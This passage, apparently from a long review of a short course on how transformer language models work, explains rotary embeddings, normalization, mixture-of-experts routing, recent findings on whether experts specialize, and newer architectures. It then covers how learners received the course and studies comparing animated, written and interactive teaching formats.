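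Stack Overflow (2024) gives the more general reason that models with the original position vectors have trouble with texts longer than those they were trained on. Rotary embeddings make it easier to extend a model to longer texts, though developers usually still adjust the rotation speeds and train the model further on long texts.

The lesson's updated drawing of the block also moves normalization, the step that keeps the numbers on a track within a reasonable range. If F stands for self-attention or the feed-forward network, the two arrangements are

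- 2017: norm(x + F(x))
- now: x + F(norm(x))

In the newer version, the vector x travels up the stack without rescaling, which makes deep models more stable to train. Many models also use a simpler normalization called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared values and then multiplies each value by a learned scale. Before that multiplication, (3, 4) becomes about (0.85, 1.13). Yuval notes that the additions around the layers were already part of the 2017 design and are just easier to see in the new drawing.

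### How mixture of experts works

The twelfth lesson covers mixture of experts, which replaces the single feed-forward network in a block with several, called experts. A small network called the router chooses among them for each token, separately in every block. Grootendorst's *A Visual Guide to Mixture of Experts (MoE)* covers the subject in more depth than Yuval's notes on the video, with more than 50 drawings.

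The router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert. Suppose that there are four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and that the model uses two per token. In the variant that Grootendorst calls KeepTopK, the router sets all but the two highest scores to minus infinity and then applies the softmax. The weights are

e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0) = 0.73 and e^1.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0) = 0.27

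and the output is 0.73 × E₁(x) + 0.27 × E₂(x), where E₁ and E₂ are the chosen experts. The other two do no work for this token. Some models apply the softmax to all four scores first and keep the top two results, 0.64 and 0.23, without rescaling them to add up to 1.

Without correction, this system tends to collapse into using only a few experts. An expert that learns faster gets chosen more often, so it gets more training and improves further. To prevent this, designers can add random noise to the scores or a penalty to the training objective. One version of the penalty adds up each expert's router probabilities over a batch and calculates the coefficient of variation of the totals, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For four experts, the coefficient is 0 if every total is 25 and about 1.04 if the totals are 70, 10, 10 and 10. If the penalty is too strong, it can outweigh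 the main goal of predicting text.

Even a balanced router can send too many tokens to one expert in a particular batch. Designers therefore often set an expert capacity:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 800 tokens, four experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert accepts up to 250 tokens. The Switch Transformer, an early model of this kind from Google, sends each token to one expert. If 560 of the 800 tokens (70%) went to the same expert, 310 would exceed its capacity, skip the layer and continue to the next block with their vectors unchanged. A higher factor lets fewer tokens skip the layer but reserves computation that may go unused.

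Grootendorst's main example is Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per block and uses two for each token, so only about 12.8 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters are active. The total is lower than the 56 billion the name suggests because only the feed-forward networks exist in eight versions. The experts account for about 45 billion parameters, and the rest, mostly attention, is used for every token. For the same reason, the summary in a Waterloo NLP lecture, "8x the params, but only 2x the compute", applies only to the expert layers. A computer still has to load all the parameters, which take up about 93 gigabytes at 16 bits, even though the model does about as much arithmetic per token as one with 13 billion parameters.

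### Whether experts specialize by subject

Grootendorst warns in the guide that experts don't specialize in subjects such as psychology or biology, and that "at most" they learn syntactic information about words. According to Yuval's notes, the lesson makes the same point, with experts for punctuation, verbs, conjunctions and visual descriptions as examples. The guide's specialization figure comes from an encoder model, according to a caption, and Grootendorst adds that experts in decoder models, the kind covered in this part of the course, don't seem to specialize in the same way. For decoders, he uses a figure from the Mixtral paper, in which the choice of expert seems to follow syntax more than subject.

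Newer research contradicts the stronger part of his claim. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per block and uses eight. They trained a second network to break a block's expert output into about a million features, similar to those in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The output is a weighted sum, so they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each feature. In the block they examined most closely, exactly one expert contributed at least a fifth for 62% of the features. According to GPT-5.5's descriptions, one expert's features were mostly about Java and Android, another's about front-end web code, and a third's about natural geography and weather, which is close to the kind of subject expert that Grootendorst rules out.

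Other researchers find narrower or more mixed roles. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) automatically labelled hundreds of experts and concluded that they perform specific tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose each expert, and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. If an expert specialised in one subject, its features should fall into a single group, while random features would fall into about 17. The average was 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, a fully open model. Features from one broad subject could fall into several of these narrow groups, but the result still suggests that experts have several separate jobs.

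Lasy and colleagues suggest that load balancing contributes to this. A small batch may contain only a few subjects, but the penalty still pushes the router to spread the batch's tokens over all the experts, which keeps any one expert from handling a whole subject.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. In six models, they identified the 6.25% of individual units inside the experts that were most important for each of five domains: chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these units, while samples from different domains shared only 15–24%. Each domain's units were spread unevenly over experts that also served other domains. Between 13% and 23% of the experts held 66–83% of the units specific to a given domain, and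 the router sent these experts more of that domain's tokens.

Experts can also differ by language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found a measurable preference for Hebrew or English in 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model and about a quarter of those in a Nemotron model.

Grootendorst's warning is still useful against the idea that a router sends medical questions to a medical expert. But his alternative, that experts specialize in kinds of words, is too narrow for recent models, whose experts often respond to topics and tasks as well. The number of experts may explain part of the difference, since each expert has to cover much more in a model with eight than in one with 128. Herbst and colleagues found a related trend in the units inside experts, which were more often specific to one concept in models that use a smaller share of their experts, and less often in Mixtral.

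### What newer models do differently

Much of the Transformer block in the eleventh lesson is still standard. Oakland University's *The Modern Transformer Block* shows a "2026 modern" version with normalization first, grouped-query attention, rotary embeddings and the gated feed-forward network that also appears in the Phi-3 printout. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, alternate between full attention and attention over a 128-token window, the arrangement Alammar describes.

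DeepSeek's models depart further from the course. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values of all 128 heads from it. With 61 layers and 576 numbers stored in each, the cache takes about 69 KiB per token. This is little more than half the size of Llama 3.1 8B's cache per token, even though DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. Moonshot AI used the same method in Kimi K2 in 2025.

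DeepSeek-V3 also has a shared expert in each mixture-of-experts layer, which processes every token alongside eight experts that the router picks from 256. The shared expert can handle what all tokens need, so the others don't each have to learn it. Some models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, have no shared expert. To balance the load, DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a small adjustment to each expert's score. The adjustment rises when the expert gets too few tokens, and it affects only which experts are chosen, not how their outputs are weighted.

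Hybrid models replace most attention layers with layers that use linear attention or a similar recurrent method. These layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text and update it after each token, much like the hidden state of the recurrent networks in the fourth lesson. Their memory use doesn't grow with the text, but the summary can't hold every detail of a long text, so designers keep some full attention layers. *Super Apriel* (2026) cites several earlier hybrids, including Nemotron-H, which combines transformer layers with a recurrent design called Mamba.

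Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses full attention in only 12 of its 48 layers. Each of those 12 layers has two key-value heads of 256 values each, so the formula from the Llama exercise gives 2 × 12 × 2 × 256 × 2 bytes, or 24 KiB of KV cache per token.

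## How learners and educators received the course

There is very little public evidence of what learners thought of the course. No enrolment figure is available, and no detailed independent review seems to exist. In January 2026, the data behind the course page had a review count of zero.

That zero is probably due more to the platform than to learners' opinions. DeepLearning.AI asks for feedback through its own form, according to its learner page *Accessing Utils File and Helper Functions*. Coursera, which hosts some of the company's other courses, publishes ratings. Its page *Learner Reviews & Feedback for Generative AI with Large Language Models* lists 4.8 stars from 3,512 ratings for that DeepLearning.AI course.

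### The forum

The launch announcement on DeepLearning.AI's forum received two likes and one reply with instructions to post questions elsewhere. By April 2026, the course's own section, *Short Course Q&A How Transformer LLMs Work*, had only five threads.

| Thread | Last activity | Replies | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Jupyter Notebooks Lesson 1? | 8 February 2025 | 0 | 52 |
| Document Pdf | 15 February 2025 | 2 | 469 |
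| Some Questions | 1 March 2025 | 0 | 80 |
| How to download or copy the Transcripts for Short Courses? | 5 March 2025 | 0 | 113 |
| Missing space in the for loop I generated by myself | 18 August 2025 | 0 | 13 |

Judging by the titles, most of these learners were looking for materials or had trouble with code. "Document Pdf" had more views than the other four threads combined, so quite a few people may have wanted a written version of the lessons. One learner asked about a notebook for lesson 1, but nobody explained that only lessons 6 and 10 have notebooks.

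Learners asked about the attention mechanism in the forum for *Attention in Transformers*, a course that Alammar recommends in lesson 9. Josh Starmer, known for the statistics channel StatQuest, teaches it. The forum page, *Short Course Q&A Attention in Transformers*, lists three threads from February 2025, with 12 replies in total. In one, a learner asks why the attention formula divides by the square root of the key's length, a step that Alammar's lesson leaves out. The other two are about the matrix arithmetic and a line of Python in the code for masked self-attention.

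The numbers are tiny, but the contrast makes sense because Starmer's learners work through the formula and program it, so they run into specific difficulties. Someone who watches an animation of relevance scores has less to get stuck on. The forum may therefore have few posts because learners understood everything, or because they didn't notice what they didn't understand.

### What learners wrote

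A few learners published notes. Yuval's are the most substantial and cover the later lessons in detail. Others are closer to outlines. An anonymous blog post called *Introduction* closely summarizes the first video in bullet points and adds little to it. One learner's index of lecture notes on the course lists two sets, and another page, headed "Lecture Series", consists mostly of the official course description.

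Mussadiq Ali's *What Actually Happens Inside Self-Attention?*, a short post on the programmers' site DEV Community, is more revealing because it explains attention in his own words. Ali credits the course for his diagram, and he evidently remembered Alammar's two-step explanation, because he also divides attention into relevance scoring and combining information.

Ali's post gets some details wrong. It says that after attention a token "knows the entire sentence context". That is true of an encoder such as BERT, but in the decoder-only models that Alammar explains, masking hides all later tokens. Ali also concludes that language models "are not memorizing sequences", although Alammar first explains the feed-forward network as storing which words follow which. One post is not enough to tell what learners in general took away, but both mistakes are easy to make after a lesson that concentrates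 on attention.

### Praise for the authors' other work

Most of the praise for Alammar and Grootendorst is for their articles and book. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, lists them first among five recommended teachers and writers in *My favourite explainers of Transformers, LLMs and related technology* (2025). He calls *The Illustrated Transformer* "a fantastic starting point", strongly recommends *Hands-On Large Language Models* to other librarians, and likes the pair's newsletters. He doesn't mention the course, which had been out for more than five months when he wrote.

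Tay first read Alammar's article in 2020 or 2021, didn't understand all of it, and says some details "still remain hazy now". For more depth, he suggests Cameron Wolfe, a machine learning scientist at Netflix, whose style he finds similar but with more formulas and citations.

In *Free Preview*, a reading list for engineers and researchers, Singh also recommends starting with *The Illustrated Transformer*. He values it for showing both the mathematics and how data moves through the system.

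At least one university teacher has used the book. Whitney (2025) credits it in *News, Model, Attention*, his slides for a course on applied language models at San Diego State University. The slides include Phi-3-mini and the example in which "Dear" has a probability of 40%, which also appear in the videos. Unlike the videos, the slides also include a dot product calculated by hand for two words of "Your journey starts with one step" and the full attention formulas, with the division by the square root. Whitney dated the slides 4 February 2025, the day before the DeepLearning.AI course came out, so they can't show whether he later assigned that course. There is no sign so far that other universities have assigned it.

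The liveliest discussion was also about the article, Alammar's *The Illustrated Transformer*, which reached 500 points in December 2025 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One engineer wrote that the pictures had helped him learn but that he had hardly needed the knowledge in his job. He also warned against predicting a model's behaviour from its architecture. He recalled that most people who tried this in 2023 wrongly concluded that language models would never do well on new mathematics or programming problems.

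Other commenters on Alammar's article soon gave an example of this problem. One argued from the way transformers handle position that models write better code when they add many comments, because the comments serve as a scratchpad. Another used the same form of argument to conclude the opposite, that comments compete for attention and make the code worse. Both conclusions were consistent with the architecture, but neither commenter had tested anything, as the first admitted.

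Several engineers disagreed with the warning. One said that people who know the internals are better at finding faults and less easily fooled by a good first result. His test for an AI engineer was speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens and a larger one check them. Building it requires handling the probabilities for every position, which is difficult for someone who treats the model as a black box.

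This disagreement matters because DeepLearning.AI advertises the course as a way to use language models "more effectively". That claim is easier to defend for engineering matters such as memory, speed and context length, which follow fairly directly from a model's design. The sceptic has the better case on predicting whether a model will get a particular answer right.

### Whether the format teaches

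Another reader in the Hacker News thread found Transformer Explainer, an interactive web page, much easier to follow than the article. A different reader had watched the videos by 3Blue1Brown, a popular mathematics channel on YouTube, and still didn't understand queries and keys.

The makers of Transformer Explainer have compared these same formats in an experiment. The page runs GPT-2 in the browser, so learners can type their own text, change the temperature and see the probabilities move. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Explainer*, whose full study appeared in 2026, randomly assigned 90 people with little knowledge of generative AI to one of three resources:

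- the interactive page
- Alammar's article *The Illustrated GPT-2*
- the 3Blue1Brown videos

The researchers removed material on other subjects from the article and videos. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes, then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions on topics such as what queries, keys and values do.

Users of the interactive page answered 73.3% of questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for each comparison). They outperformed the article's readers most clearly on how the model uses probabilities to choose a token, which they could try on the page. Scores were comparatively low on the feed-forward network, the only topic without an interactive element.

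The video group judged its own learning less accurately. Viewers rated their understanding about as highly as users of the interactive page did, but scored as low on the quiz as the article's readers. One viewer said the material was "not confusing, but hard to retain". This is a reason to be cautious about the "oh, that's it" reaction Ng describes in the introduction, since a smooth explanation can leave people more confident than their recall justifies.

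None of the participants in the experiment took Alammar and Grootendorst's course, which combines narrated animation with Alammar's way of drawing a model and includes two notebooks that let learners change the input. Some viewers in the experiment asked for short quizzes along the way. The course has a single quiz at the end, and in January 2026 it was open only to paying members.

The experiment has other limits. Cho and colleagues were testing their own tool, and they used one-sided tests, which look only for an advantage in the expected direction. They excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mainly for failing checks of their engagement with the material. The quiz came straight after the session and left out detailed mathematics, so it didn't measure what people remember a month later or whether they could read a technical paper.

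Animation by itself probably helps a little. *Simulation and symbolic thinking in equations representing change* (2025) summarizes Berney and Bétrancourt's meta-analysis of studies from many subjects, which found a small but significant advantage for animation over static pictures. Animations worked better with spoken narration than with written text. These results slightly favour the course over Alammar's articles. But *Comparison of graph and animation* (Zhuang and Liu, 2022) describes the individual studies as contradictory, and general findings about animation may not apply to a subject as abstract as attention.

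In *AnimatedLLM*, Kasner and Dušek (2026) classify Alammar's earlier articles as static material, useful for self-study but not interactive. Their web application lets people step through recorded runs of real models. They tried it at events for high school students and report generally positive feedback, but they didn't measure learning.

Interactivity doesn't always produce better results either. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 605 people one of four topics and gave them an interactive tutorial, a PDF of the same content or no tutorial. After adjusting for earlier scores, the researchers found that neither the PDF group nor the group without a tutorial did significantly worse overall than the interactive group.

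In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, all three groups did somewhat worse on the second set of questions about language models than on the first. People who had no tutorial also did worse, so the second set may have been harder. The tutorial was about bias, and learners hid a word in a sentence to see how a model would fill the gap, so the result provides little evidence about teaching the transformer's architecture.

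PatchLens, a newer tool, goes beyond the architecture to address how a particular model connects a prompt with its answer, a question the course's notebook leaves open. It shows which words the model's internal vectors are closest to at each layer. Learners can drag a vector from a run about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, which changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared the tool with Transformer Explainer in an experiment with 61 non-experts.

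| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 people | 1 person |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 10% | 45% |
| Mentioned difficulty operating the tool | 35% | 10% |

The difference in scores is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 points in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. A quarter of the gap came from one question that used the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach.

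The complaints about jargon are more relevant to Alammar and Grootendorst, who also introduce embeddings, attention heads and many other terms in a short time. They do so gradually and with examples, which may make the terms easier to absorb, but nobody has tested this. In an earlier workshop by Lincroft and colleagues, the 13 participants, all philosophy graduate students, were confused that a model predicts a next token at every position of the input. Alammar's picture of parallel tracks helps explain this, and the notebook's array of scores, with one set per track, shows it in numbers.

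### Transformers in Practice

DeepLearning.AI and the chip company AMD have since made *Transformers in Practice*, a more interactive course on the same subject. Sharon Zhou, AMD's vice president of engineering and AI, teaches the course, and its forum opened in May 2026. It is for engineers who have run into slow responses, out-of-memory errors or false answers they couldn't explain.

| | How Transformer LLMs Work | Transformers in Practice |
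|---|---|---|
| Level | beginner | intermediate |
| Length | 95 minutes | 3 hours 8 minutes |
| Videos | 13 | 19 |
| Practical work | 2 notebooks | 8 code examples, 6 graded assignments for paying members |
| Main aim | understand the architecture and read papers about models | explain and fix problems with models in use |

Zhou begins with the loop that produces one token at a time and uses it to explain sampling, false answers and step-by-step reasoning. The second part covers attention, position and layers, with visualizations of attention heads and of what a model's intermediate layers would predict. The third part covers ways to run models efficiently, including the KV cache, FlashAttention, speculative decoding and quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory.

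Learners have already used the new forum more. *Course Q&A Transformers in Practice* includes a 12-reply thread about an error in a graded lab and a 9-reply thread about a visualization in which the top-k sampling setting had no effect. Longer practical exercises give learners more to ask about, including faults in the exercises. A post with lecture notes had 2,145 views, far more than any other thread there, which again suggests that learners want something to read alongside the videos.

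Both courses cover attention, the generation loop and the KV cache, but Zhou expects learners to know what weights, layers and training are. Her outline has no separate lessons on word vectors, tokenizers or mixture of experts. A beginner would do better to start with Alammar and Grootendorst's course, while an engineer with a slow or unreliable application could go straight to Zhou's.
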